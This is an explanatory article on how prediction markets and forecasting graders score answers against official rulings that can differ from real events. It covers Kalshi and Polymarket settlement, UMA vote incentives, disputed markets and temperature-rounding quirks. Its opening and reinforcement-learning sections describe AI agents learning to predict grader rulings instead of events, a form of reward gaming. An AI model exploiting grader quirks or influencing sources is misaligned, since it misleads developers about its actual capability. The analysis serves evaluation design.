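# AI agents that predict how they will be scored instead of doing the task

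## What does it mean to predict the ruling instead of the event?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers train and test agents by scoring their output, and the process that assigns the score is called the grader. When the task is forecasting, the grader compares the agent's answer with the outcome recorded in an official source, such as a weather report, price feed, company filing or vote. An answer that matches the record is usually also right about the world. But when the record differs from what happened, an agent can raise its score by learning how the record is produced, without getting any better at predicting the event itself.

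The clearest cases come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if the official answer to a question is Yes. Traders who predict the event correctly but lose money because of the ruling tend to complain in public, which makes these cases easy to find. Most of the profits documented so far went to people and simple trading programs, so the cases show that a ruling can differ from the event and that traders can profit from the difference. How language models behave when the two differ has to be judged from separate evidence.

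### The parts of a question

The question "Will the high in this city reach 88°F today?" asks about an event, meaning something that happens in the world, which here is how hot the air gets. Settling the question also requires a named source and resolution rules. The named source is the publication or data feed used to decide the answer, such as a government weather office's daily report. The resolution rules are the written terms for turning the source's content into an answer, including deadlines and exceptions. The ruling is the answer that goes on record after the rules are applied to the source, and the money or score depends only on that ruling.

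Real contracts state all of this in a sentence. Solflare's *Highest temperature in NYC on Jun 8, 2026?* (2026), a page in a crypto-wallet app that displays such contracts, gives the terms for one range, which resolves to Yes if the National Weather Service's daily climatological report puts the day's high in Central Park between 72 and 73°F. Temperatures elsewhere in New York don't affect the ruling, even if Queens is five degrees hotter.

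The contract terms matter more than a newcomer would guess. *NHIGH*, the US exchange Kalshi's terms for contracts on New York's daily high, makes "greater than" strict. If the contract is for "greater than 88 degrees" and the report shows 88, the answer is No, so a trader who wants to bet on the city *reaching* 88 has to buy "greater than 87". Under the same terms, Kalshi ignores any correction the Weather Service makes after the contract expires, so the government's final figure for the day and the ruling can differ permanently. Kalshi's help page *Weather Markets* warns that phone weather apps don't count, and that in summer the "day" runs from 1:00 AM to 12:59 AM the next morning because the climate reports stay on standard time. Interactive Brokers also tells its customers that a single station's live readings, hourly airport reports and daily report need not match.

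### What prices, scores and rewards measure

A Yes contract pays $1 if the ruling is Yes and nothing if it is No, and a No contract does the reverse. If Yes trades at 54 cents, a buyer risks 54 cents to win 46 and breaks even if the ruling is Yes 54% of the time. If the true chance of a Yes ruling is p, the buyer's expected profit on each contract, in dollars, is p minus 0.54. People buy if they think p is higher than 0.54 and sell if they think it is lower, which moves the price near the crowd's estimate. This is why traders read 54 cents as "54% likely".

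That reading is approximate because fees, the wait for settlement (the payment once the ruling is final) and a shortage of traders all distort the price. More importantly, the 54% refers to the ruling, since traders earn nothing for being right about the weather itself.

Forecasters who don't trade are often given a Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the probability they stated and the ruling, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the ruling is Yes and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is No. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

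Statisticians like the Brier score because it rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of a Yes is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't control p(1 − p), which comes from plain uncertainty. The other part is zero only when q equals p. So the best policy is to report exactly what one believes about p, which here is the probability of a Yes *ruling*. A forecaster who honestly reports the probability of the event instead gets no credit for doing so if the two probabilities differ.

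Reinforcement learning trains a model to predict the ruling, even when the ruling differs from the event. The model produces an answer, the grader returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. For a forecasting model, a natural reward is 1 minus the Brier score. Suppose the temperature did hit 88, but the contract was for "greater than 88", so the recorded outcome is No. The model makes four attempts at the question and gives Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards are 0.19, 0.51, 0.75 and 0.91, with an average of 0.59. A common type of algorithm compares each reward with that average, so it strengthens the reasoning that led to 0.5 and 0.3 and weakens the reasoning that led to 0.9 and 0.7, which gave the most weight to the heat.

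The event affects training only through the ruling, and the reward formula has no term for how the agent arrived at its number. A model can therefore learn to predict odd rulings if they follow a regular pattern, though it learns almost nothing from a single odd ruling among thousands.

### Who decides

Someone or something has to turn the source into a ruling, and the two best-known prediction markets go about it in very different ways.

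Kalshi determines outcomes in-house. For the New York contract, trading stops at 11:59 PM on the day itself, and the Weather Service normally publishes its report the next morning. Kalshi takes the maximum temperature from the report at the first 7:00 or 8:00 AM after the release, or after a week if no data arrive. It waits until 11:00 AM if the figure conflicts with the six-hour or 24-hour highs in the airport-style station reports, or if the final report shows a lower high than an earlier version. It then checks the number against the contract's condition and pays the winning side. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this step takes from one hour to more than twelve across all its markets, depending mostly on when the source delivers its data.

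Settlement is nearly mechanical for a temperature, but the exchange keeps a good deal of discretion. Under the January 2025 edition of its rulebook, Kalshi can open a review before settlement, in which an Outcome Review Committee looks at the evidence and decides the outcome within 24 hours, with no appeal. Kalshi can also replace a source that goes offline or changes significantly, even after trading has begun. If it can't determine the answer, it may pay out at the last traded price, so a contract that last traded at 10 cents pays 10 cents to the Yes side and 90 to the No side. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a March 2026 amendment that extends the last-price treatment to contracts whose main subject dies before expiry.

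Polymarket, whose contracts run on a blockchain, leaves most rulings to strangers with money at stake. It uses an oracle, a mechanism that delivers outside facts to a market that settles automatically. The oracle for most of its questions comes from a protocol called UMA and is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket describes the steps as follows.

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by putting down a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses it.
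2. For two hours anyone may dispute the proposal by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the ruling, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A dispute opens a new round with a new proposal, which again stands unless somebody disputes it.
4. After another dispute, the question goes to the people who hold UMA's digital token. They debate for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord and then vote for about 48 more.

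An undisputed question takes about two hours from proposal to ruling, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Voters can choose Yes or No, and Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists two other options, "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early".

Roughly 98.5% of markets end without a vote, according to Shepstone (2026) in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. When there is a vote, each voter's weight depends on how many tokens they hold. Voters commit to a hidden choice, reveal it later, and can lose part of their stake if they end up against the majority. The designers hope that people who can't coordinate will each pick the answer they expect the others to pick, and that the truth will be the obvious choice. They may be right, but a UMA voter is still forecasting the ruling. A voter who is sure of the facts, but equally sure that the majority will read the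 rules differently, has a financial reason to vote with the majority. Any bets that voters hold on the answer could also influence their votes.

Polymarket doesn't use UMA for short-term price markets, such as whether bitcoin goes up or down in a given hour. The ruling instead comes from comparing an average price at the start with another at the end, both supplied by an automatic feed from the data provider Chainlink. Shepstone notes that a company team makes the rulings on Polymarket's separate US exchange, much as at Kalshi.

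The same event can therefore get different rulings. During Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B came on stage, danced, and appeared to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether she would perform. Shepstone recounts that Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and paid the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No, while Polymarket ruled Yes and paid the full dollar. Kalshi's 0.26 is a strange outcome to score a forecaster against, because it reflects the opinion of whoever traded last rather than a verdict on whether she performed. To get the best possible Brier score, a forecaster would have had to predict that last price.

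### The arithmetic of the gap

The relation between event and ruling fits on one line:

P(ruling yes) = P(yes | event) · P(event) + P(yes | no event) · P(no event)

Here P(yes | event) is the chance of a Yes ruling given that the event really happened, and P(yes | no event) is the chance of a Yes ruling given that it didn't. Suppose a careful forecaster gives the city a 70% chance of reaching 88°F. Suppose also that when it does reach 88 the ruling is Yes only 75% of the time, because the official station sits in a cool spot, say, and that when it doesn't the ruling is still Yes 5% of the time. Then

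P(ruling yes) = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.525 + 0.015 = 0.54.

A contract bought at 60 cents loses 6 cents on average, even though the weather forecast is sound. A trader who considers only the weather forecast would expect an average profit of 10 cents.

The same numbers show how much each kind of knowledge is worth to a forecaster under the Brier score:

| What the forecaster knows | Probability stated | Expected Brier score |
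|---|---|---|
| The 70% chance of the event, nothing about the rules | 0.70 | 0.274 |
| The 70% chance, and how rulings relate to events | 0.54 | 0.248 |
| Whether the event happened, nothing about the rules | 1 or 0 | 0.190 |
| Whether the event happened, and how rulings relate to events | 0.75 or 0.05 | 0.146 |
| The ruling itself | 1 or 0 | 0 |

Knowing the weather helps a lot in this example, more than knowing the rules does. But even a forecaster who knows whether the city reached 88 can't get below 0.146, because the record may not match what happened. Only a forecaster who already knows the ruling can get to zero, and they can do it without any opinion about the weather.

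These probabilities are invented, and they are too pessimistic for an ordinary temperature contract. If P(yes | event) is 1 and P(yes | no event) is 0, the formula reduces to P(event), so predicting the ruling is the same as predicting the event. That is probably close to the truth for most questions with a clean source. The 98.5% figure weakly supports this, because traders with money at stake would presumably object more often if rulings were often wrong. But an undisputed ruling isn't necessarily correct, and a $750 bond discourages small objections.

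The formula does make it awkward to judge a forecaster from outside. A stated probability of 0.54 could come from someone who thinks the city has a 70% chance of reaching 88 and knows the station runs cool, or from someone who thinks the chance is 54% and trusts the station completely. Both would get the same score on this question. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to ask them about the event separately or test them on questions resolved by a different source.

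### Four routes to a score

A forecaster who knows no more than anyone else about the event can still do better than the rest in four ways.

- The wording of the rules. Polymarket's bitcoin markets count an unchanged price as Up, so "Up" covers slightly more than the word suggests. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of how UMA has ruled, has a stronger case: in markets on executive orders, an order that the president signs in time but that doesn't appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day counts as No.
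- The quirks of the measurement. Here the rules are clear and the advantage lies in knowing the instrument: where the thermometer stands, how the station rounds, which hours belong to the day.
- Timing. Between an event, its publication and the moment prices reflect it there is a delay, or latency. A trader who reads the published figure while the old price still stands is in the bottom row of the table, at least for a few seconds.
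- Influence over the source. Someone who can warm the thermometer or lean on the official who files the report doesn't need to predict the ruling, because they can produce it.

Trading on a market's wording, measurement or timing can be lawful, and the exchanges more or less expect it. Polymarket tells its users to "always read the resolution rules before trading." Kalshi warns that preliminary readings in its hourly temperature markets may differ from the final value because of rounding and conversion. A trader who follows this advice is doing research, and so is one who refreshes the Weather Service's page faster than everyone else.

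In the United States, whether a trade is legal depends mainly on how the trader got the information. *CFTC Enforcement Director Discusses Top Priorities, Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (Meister, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 speech by David Miller, head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges. By his account, the agency can prosecute people who breach a legal duty, such as an employment or nondisclosure agreement, by trading on important non-public information or passing it to others who trade. A separate provision bars government employees from trading on non-public information about government action. Trading before others have the information can therefore be legal or illegal. Someone who trades after being the first to read a public web page breaches no duty, but a meteorologist who trades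 on tomorrow's report before her office releases it very likely does.

Exchange rules go further than the law on this point. The 2025 rulebook bars anyone who works for a contract's source from trading that contract, whether or not they have seen inside information. Solflare's *Highest temperature in San Francisco on Jun 7, 2026?* (2026) shows the same ban on a June 2026 contract, along with a ban on anyone who holds important non-public information about the temperature. Kalshi's rulebook also excludes every trader with any direct or indirect influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence".

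The exchange bears part of the responsibility for preventing manipulation before anyone trades. Meister and colleagues note that it must certify only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and InGame (2026) reports that CFTC staff expect new contract filings to name the data source and assess how well that source would resist tampering.

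## How can a correct forecast of the event lose under the rules?

A bet on the right event can lose when the contract's wording, or the exchange's later reading of it, makes the ruling depend on something slightly different. The event and the basis for the ruling usually coincide, but they differed over a small sale of bitcoin in May 2026.

### The Strategy contract

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket listed a series of contracts on whether Strategy would sell any by a given date. Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm writing for its trading clients, gives the original terms. A contract resolved to Yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 PM Eastern time on the date in the title. The primary source was "information from MSTR and onchain data", where MSTR is the company's stock ticker and onchain data are the public records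 of bitcoin transfers. A consensus of credible reporting was the backup.

On Monday, June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31. The Yes price on the "by May 31" contract jumped from about 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought roughly 700,000 contracts at around 76 cents and called it free arbitrage. At 1:00 PM, Polymarket added a note to the contract's page saying that no source had confirmed a sale within the time frame and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds.

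Two proposals to resolve the market as No were both disputed, which sent the question to a vote of UMA token holders. About 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

Hardly anyone doubted the sale once the filing was out, so P(event) in the previous section's formula was 1 and the price measured only P(yes | event), the chance of a Yes ruling given that the sale had happened. The trader who paid 76 cents put up about $532,000 to win $168,000, which makes sense only if that chance is above 76%. Calling the trade arbitrage meant treating that chance as 100%. The price collapsed after Polymarket's note, although nobody had learned anything new about Strategy's bitcoin.

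Traders argued for two readings of the rules. On one, the date of the sale governs, and the answer is Yes. The rules use the verb "sells" and set a deadline, but don't mention an announcement. They also make Strategy's own information the primary source, and Strategy dated the sale to May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes a trader called willo2, who claims to have lost $500,000, arguing that if confirmation had to arrive by May 31, the market would have closed that day, and it didn't.

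If the date of confirmation governs, the answer is No, because no source showed a sale by midnight on May 31. There is a decent practical case for this reading, since if late disclosures count, a company could reveal a May sale in August and prove a No ruling wrong. But an exchange could reduce that risk by waiting a week or two before ruling, and the original terms contained no disclosure deadline. On the text alone, the sale-date reading looks stronger. Galaxy agrees and calls the note a retroactive rule change, but it disclosed that it held Yes contracts, so its opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

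The 98.6% is weak evidence about which reading was right, because nobody knows how UMA voters would have voted without Polymarket's note. Polymarket officially treats its notes as guidance and gives voters the final say, but Galaxy writes that in practice voters treat the notes as binding and have never overturned one. Before the vote ended, Willo2 likewise predicted that voters would have to ratify the outcome even if they thought it ridiculous.

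The contract for June 30 resolved to Yes without a dispute, and both readings support that result because the sale and the filing both came before the end of June. The sale, the filing and the named source were the same for both contracts, so a forecaster who was right about all three could still win on one contract and lose on the other, depending on whether the filing came before the deadline.

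The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports trading volume of more than $60 million for the May 31 contract, which is the better figure for the dispute. Galaxy's figure of $301 million appears to cover the whole series. Both figures overstate what people stood to lose because they count every trade, including repeated trades of the same contracts. In July, two holders of Yes contracts, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026).

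Someone forecasting the event would have answered Yes if they had foreseen the sale, but forecasting the ruling meant estimating the chance that a sale would both happen and be publicly confirmed by the deadline, which can only be lower. The deadline was a Sunday night, so a sale late in the preceding week was unlikely to become public in time. Traders could have taken a hint from the older precedent on late-published executive orders, but those rules were explicit about publication and the Strategy rules weren't. The 80-cent price suggests that most people trading that morning expected the sale date to decide the outcome.

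### Performing, leaving office, winning an election

In the Strategy dispute, everyone agreed on the facts and argued about a date. The dispute over Cardi B's appearance at the 2026 Super Bowl was about whether it counted as performing. The law firm Steptoe puts the trading at $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket. Polymarket ruled Yes because she had appeared live and in person. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". Cardi B had no microphone, and because Kalshi couldn't tell whether she had sung, it settled the market at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes.

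Someone who predicted only whether Cardi B would join the show would have said Yes and been right about the event. The best prediction of the ruling was Yes on Polymarket and, going by Kalshi's exclusion, No on Kalshi. If a grader takes these outcomes at face value, a confident Yes gets a perfect Brier score of 0 against Polymarket's ruling but (1 − 0.26)² = 0.55 against Kalshi's, which is worse than a coin flip. A confident No gets 1 against Polymarket's ruling and 0.07 against Kalshi's.

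Kalshi's contract on Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had clearer rules, and they surprised people more. Its title was about whether he would be "out as Supreme Leader". After reports on February 28, 2026 that he had been killed, many traders expected the full dollar. But under the terms, which *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reproduces, if he left solely because he died, Kalshi would set payouts "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)". Yes holders received 39.5 cents, and Kalshi refunded fees, as The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports. According to DeFi Rate, about $21.7 million had traded by then. InGame adds that closing the market took about 19 hours and two clarifications, and that Kalshi absorbed losses.

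A little algebra shows how much the death clause should have mattered. Let r be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline, d the chance that he dies in office before it, and x the price of a Yes contract. If the price stays put until he dies, the contract pays $1 with probability r, x with probability d, and nothing otherwise. A fair price then satisfies

x = r + dx, so x = r / (1 − d).

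Suppose r is 2% and d is 38% (invented figures). Someone forecasting the event would put the chance that the leader leaves office at 40% and pay up to 40 cents. Someone forecasting the ruling would pay up to 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3 cents. If the leader dies, a trader who bought at 39.5 cents just gets that money back, unless the price has risen since. The actual price of 39.5 cents doesn't prove that traders missed the clause, because some may have hoped to resell at a higher price or thought removal likely, but it would be surprising if most of them had understood the clause's effect.

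Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the clause by saying that the exchange designs its rules "to prevent people from profiting from death". The policy is sensible, and Kalshi had written it down before anyone traded, so the case is much clearer than Strategy's. Michigan Public (2026) reports that traders were angry partly because Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days. A Discord user who had predicted the event correctly complained of losing out on "a 100% correct prediction".

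Later contracts on the Iran war used vaguer terms. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders disputed a market on a peace deal in June because the contract required "permanent" peace and the two sides had reached an interim agreement. A forecaster who had foreseen the agreement still had to guess how other people would interpret "permanent".

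In the Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024, the official source was in doubt. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition published copies of tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed a large win for its candidate, Edmundo González. Under Polymarket's rules, official Venezuelan information was the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. UMA's voters ruled for González. A forecaster asked who would get the most votes should have said González, and this time the ruling matched that forecast. People who correctly predicted that the council would announce a Maduro victory lost if they assumed the announcement would decide the contract. Anyone who bet on Maduro because they took "winning" to mean taking office also lost, even though he stayed in power.

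It is hard to find one rule that predicts the rulings in these cases. In Venezuela the voters chose the evidence over the official announcement, while in the Strategy case they followed the platform's note over the company's own filing. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes another case, a market on whether the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules pointed to a tracking website that showed more than $3 billion, but Protos calls the underlying figures false. Someone predicting the real cuts would have given the opposite answer to someone predicting the website's total.

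### Why voters predict one another

The tokens that UMA takes from voters in the minority go to those in the majority. The effect on a voter is easy to work out. Take someone with too few tokens to change the result, and let m be their estimate of the chance that the majority will choose Yes. Being in the majority earns them g and being in the minority costs them c. The expected advantage of voting Yes over voting No is

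[mg − (1 − m)c] − [(1 − m)g − mc] = (2m − 1)(g + c).

This is positive whenever m is above one half, so the voter should vote Yes exactly when they expect most others to. Their own opinion of the right answer matters only as evidence of how others will vote. The survey *SoK* (2025) calls this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose.

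Voters can converge on the truth (what economists call a Schelling point) when the facts are plain. But if the wording is unclear, they need something else to converge on, such as a note from Polymarket or the announced vote of a large token holder.

*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for the financial weekly Barron's, describes how voters and Polymarket's staff both influenced a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had said publicly that he and Xi had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On the evening of Sunday, March 29, the Yes price climbed as high as 96.5 cents without any new reports of a call, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power had announced a vote for Yes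 on Discord. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No. A forecaster who believed Trump's account would have predicted Yes and lost. Predicting the ruling required a view about what the Discord user would do on Sunday and what Polymarket's staff would do by Tuesday, and very little knowledge of diplomacy.

Voters can also agree on a false answer. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the market resolved to Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. *SoK* uses this market to illustrate how voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed the other side. At the time of that survey, five wallets controlled 45.6%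 of the votes, and thirteen controlled more than the 65% needed to pass a result.

A bet on the outcome gives a voter a reason to vote differently only if their vote might swing the result. For voters with many tokens, that incentive can be considerable. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the tokens available to vote on them. In 24 of the markets, a successful manipulation could have been worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote. This is an upper limit on the incentive, since it treats all the outstanding money as the manipulator's potential gain, and it doesn't show that anyone tried to manipulate a vote.

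### Who votes

The Wall Street Journal examined the voters in May 2026, in an analysis that Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, wrote up. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the findings:

- The Journal could link at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts.
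- In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.
- In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

*Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) reports that more than 300 disputes, or one in five, had a voter with a stake in the outcome. Devor, writing for Barron's, reviewed a random sample of 50 markets that went to a UMA vote and found a much higher proportion. Voters had active bets in 36 of them and always voted the way they had bet. The two proportions aren't directly comparable because the analyses drew on different sets of disputes and may have linked wallets to accounts differently.

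The perfect match between bets and votes could reflect either self-interest or conviction, since a person who thinks the rules favour Yes will buy Yes and vote Yes, in either order. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need cases where a voter's bet conflicts with their honest reading of the rules, but public blockchain records don't show what voters believed. A former member of a voting committee, known as Scout, openly defended voting on his own bets. He argued that voters without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

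Polymarket replied that UMA penalises incorrect votes and that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past twelve months. That figure measures how often votes take place, not whether they are fair. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any outcomes. If he is right, that is reassuring about manipulation, but the votes are still concentrated.

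Some people seem to be good at predicting the votes on disputed markets. An older DL News investigation found that wallets belonging to prominent members of one trading channel had won thousands of dollars on such markets and rarely lost. One member, who denied any wrongdoing, ranked among the ten biggest winners on seven of them. Winnings alone don't show whether someone is good at predicting votes or at persuading voters.

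### How often disputes happen

The best figure on disputes comes from *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026). Traders formally challenged 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 Polymarket markets that were created between January 2023 and May 2026 and have a usable record of their settlement steps. About a third of the markets in the wider dataset have no such record, so a dispute in one of those would not be counted.

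Other counts use different denominators. Nechepurenko (2026) found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or 1.0%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. Shepstone estimates that 98.5% of markets end without a vote, which implies a rate of 1.5%, about seven times Polymarket's 0.21%. Some of the difference between these rates probably comes from growth in short, repetitive contracts, such as those on crypto prices over fifteen minutes. Nearly three-quarters of the 802,863 markets in Mahrous's full sample date from 2026, which makes older kinds of dispute look rarer.

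Most disputes that reach a vote are about timing rather than meaning. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by result, and 53.9% ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. These votes delay a ruling but don't make a correct forecast lose. If the remaining 46% applies to Polymarket's 0.21%, roughly one market in a thousand gets a contested Yes, No or undecided ruling from UMA's voters. This estimate combines two different samples, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. It also leaves out wrong rulings that nobody thought worth posting a bond to dispute, and everything Kalshi decides in-house.

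Disputes are much less rare when markets are weighted by the money traded. Mahrous finds that disputed markets accounted for 5.8% of all trading volume. A developer training a forecasting model would hardly ever meet a dispute in a random sample of Polymarket questions, but would meet far more by choosing the most heavily traded ones, which are tempting because their prices are the most informative. Researchers can remove doubtful questions by hand. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of trading by language models, excluded a Kalshi market on AI rankings because the published rankings can disagree and the outcome depended on which one the exchange chose.

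The risk of a dispute varies widely with the source a market names. In Mahrous's data, traders disputed 0.08% of markets that used an automatic price feed, 0.15% of those that relied on a sports official, and 1.01% of those with no identifiable source. The rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a given word. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, though this doesn't show that simpler wording would prevent disputes. Individual disputes are still very hard to predict. When Mahrous used a statistical model to select the riskiest 5% of markets, only about 1.7% of the selected markets ended in a dispute.

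Language models are also better at predicting how a dispute will end than at foreseeing one. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had been disputed, and asked whether each market had drawn a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a separate test, five models with web search were asked to resolve 259 markets already in dispute. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling in 232 of them, or 89.6%. Two of the other models came within two percentage points of that, and the weakest matched the ruling in 71.4%.

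Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the 89.6% may also overstate how well the tested models could forecast the rulings. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before the decision. That instruction doesn't stop a search engine from returning a later page that contains the answer, so some of the matches could be due to leakage. The test also counted only agreement with the ruling, so even a match without leakage doesn't show whether a model worked out what had happened, what the rules required, or what the voters would do.

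## How does an official measurement differ from what it measures?

A contract with clear wording and an undisputed ruling can still depend on a number that differs from what a person with a good thermometer would have read. Averaging, rounding or converting sensor readings to produce the published figure can change the result. For temperatures, these steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

### One afternoon, three highs

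Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, uses synthetic data to follow one afternoon's temperatures from a single airport station to three published highs. Patrick Brown has taught meteorology and writes for Interactive Brokers, whose affiliate ForecastEx runs its own temperature markets. By his account, the official high takes four steps:

1. The thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds, to a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit.
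2. The station averages the readings within each minute, as long as it has at least four.
3. Every minute, it averages the latest five of those one-minute values.
4. The National Weather Service rounds the highest five-minute average of the day to a whole degree and publishes it in the daily climate report.

The averaging keeps a brief puff of hot air from setting the day's high. If one ten-second reading is 89°F and the other 29 in the five minutes are 87°F, the average is only 87.07°F. An official high of 87°F means the warmest five minutes averaged between 86.5°F and 87.5°F.

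In Brown's example, the five-minute average rounds to 87°F for about half an hour, so the climate report lists a high of 87°F. The hourly weather reports that airports issue, known as METARs, show a high of 86°F. Both kinds of report use the same averages, but stations usually record the hourly readings at about 52 minutes past the hour, and the warm half-hour falls between two of them. Because hourly reports include only some of the averages, they sometimes miss a peak but shouldn't exceed it.

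The Weather Service's live viewer, the web page that traders most often watch during the day, shows 88°F. The station's software converts whole degrees Fahrenheit to whole degrees Celsius before sending them, and the Weather Service then converts them back:

87°F → (87 − 32) × 5/9 = 30.6°C → 31°C → 31 × 9/5 + 32 = 87.8°F → 88°F

The same arithmetic for the neighbouring temperatures shows which displays a trader can trust:

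| Station's reading | In Celsius | Rounded | Back in Fahrenheit | Viewer shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85°F | 29.4°C | 29°C | 84.2°F | 84°F |
| 86°F | 30.0°C | 30°C | 86.0°F | 86°F |
| 87°F | 30.6°C | 31°C | 87.8°F | 88°F |
| 88°F | 31.1°C | 31°C | 87.8°F | 88°F |
| 89°F | 31.7°C | 32°C | 89.6°F | 90°F |

A displayed 88°F could have started as 87 or 88, but a displayed 86°F can only have started as 86. This is because one Celsius degree spans 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, so every nine whole Fahrenheit values share five whole Celsius values. Four of those five each correspond to two Fahrenheit readings, and the fifth corresponds to one. The unambiguous readings come every nine degrees, at 68, 77, 86 and 95°F.

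If a displayed 88 or 90 is wrong, it is one degree too high. If a displayed 91 or 93 is wrong, it is one degree too low, because 92 displays as 91 and 94 as 93.

Whether this matters depends on where a contract's boundaries fall. One contract from June 2026 was for a Central Park high of 72 to 73°F. If the station's live feed goes through the same conversion, a displayed peak of 72 could be an official 71, and a displayed peak of 73 could be an official 74, so neither shows that the contract will pay. On the same day's contract for 78 to 79°F, both temperatures display as 79, so a displayed peak of 79 fits the range in either case. Solflare's copy of the rules includes a warning to traders about rounding but doesn't identify the affected ranges.

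Brown's account of the averaging may be slightly wrong. One reader said that the station already rounds the one-minute averages to whole degrees, and *Kalshi Weather Settlement Research* (2026), a set of notes for a planned trading bot, describes a two-minute average. Either correction could change a reading close to a half-degree, but neither would change the Celsius arithmetic. Another reader pointed out that airport reports also include coded six-hour and 24-hour highs. A trader who decodes them can often recover a peak that the hourly temperatures missed.

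### Which hours belong to the day

The climate reports stay on standard time all year, so in summer their day starts at 1:00 AM by the clock. This doesn't affect the daily high when the temperature peaks in the afternoon, as it usually does.

In July, the climate report's day starts at 1:00 AM, which can make a large difference to the recorded high when a cold front arrives at night. Suppose New York is at 79°F at 12:30 AM on a Tuesday, has cooled to 74°F by 1:00 AM, and gets no warmer than 72°F in the afternoon. Tuesday's high by the clock is 79°F, but the climate report counts that reading toward Monday and lists Tuesday's high as 74°F. A forecaster who predicted an afternoon high of 72°F would have been correct, but the contract would settle on 74°F.

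*Daily High Temperature Markets at ForecastEx* (Brown, 2025) warns traders about cold fronts because the official high can come at midnight, while most public forecasts are for the afternoon. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with six public forecasts and has to adjust for the same mismatch, since three of the forecasts predict the daytime maximum rather than the full-day maximum.

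### First figures and revised figures

Agencies often publish a figure quickly and correct it later, so a contract also has to specify which version counts. Kalshi's terms for New York's high temperature quote the Weather Service's warning that its data are "preliminary". Under those terms, corrections made after the contract expires don't count, but a correction from 88 to 87 degrees before expiry could still change the ruling.

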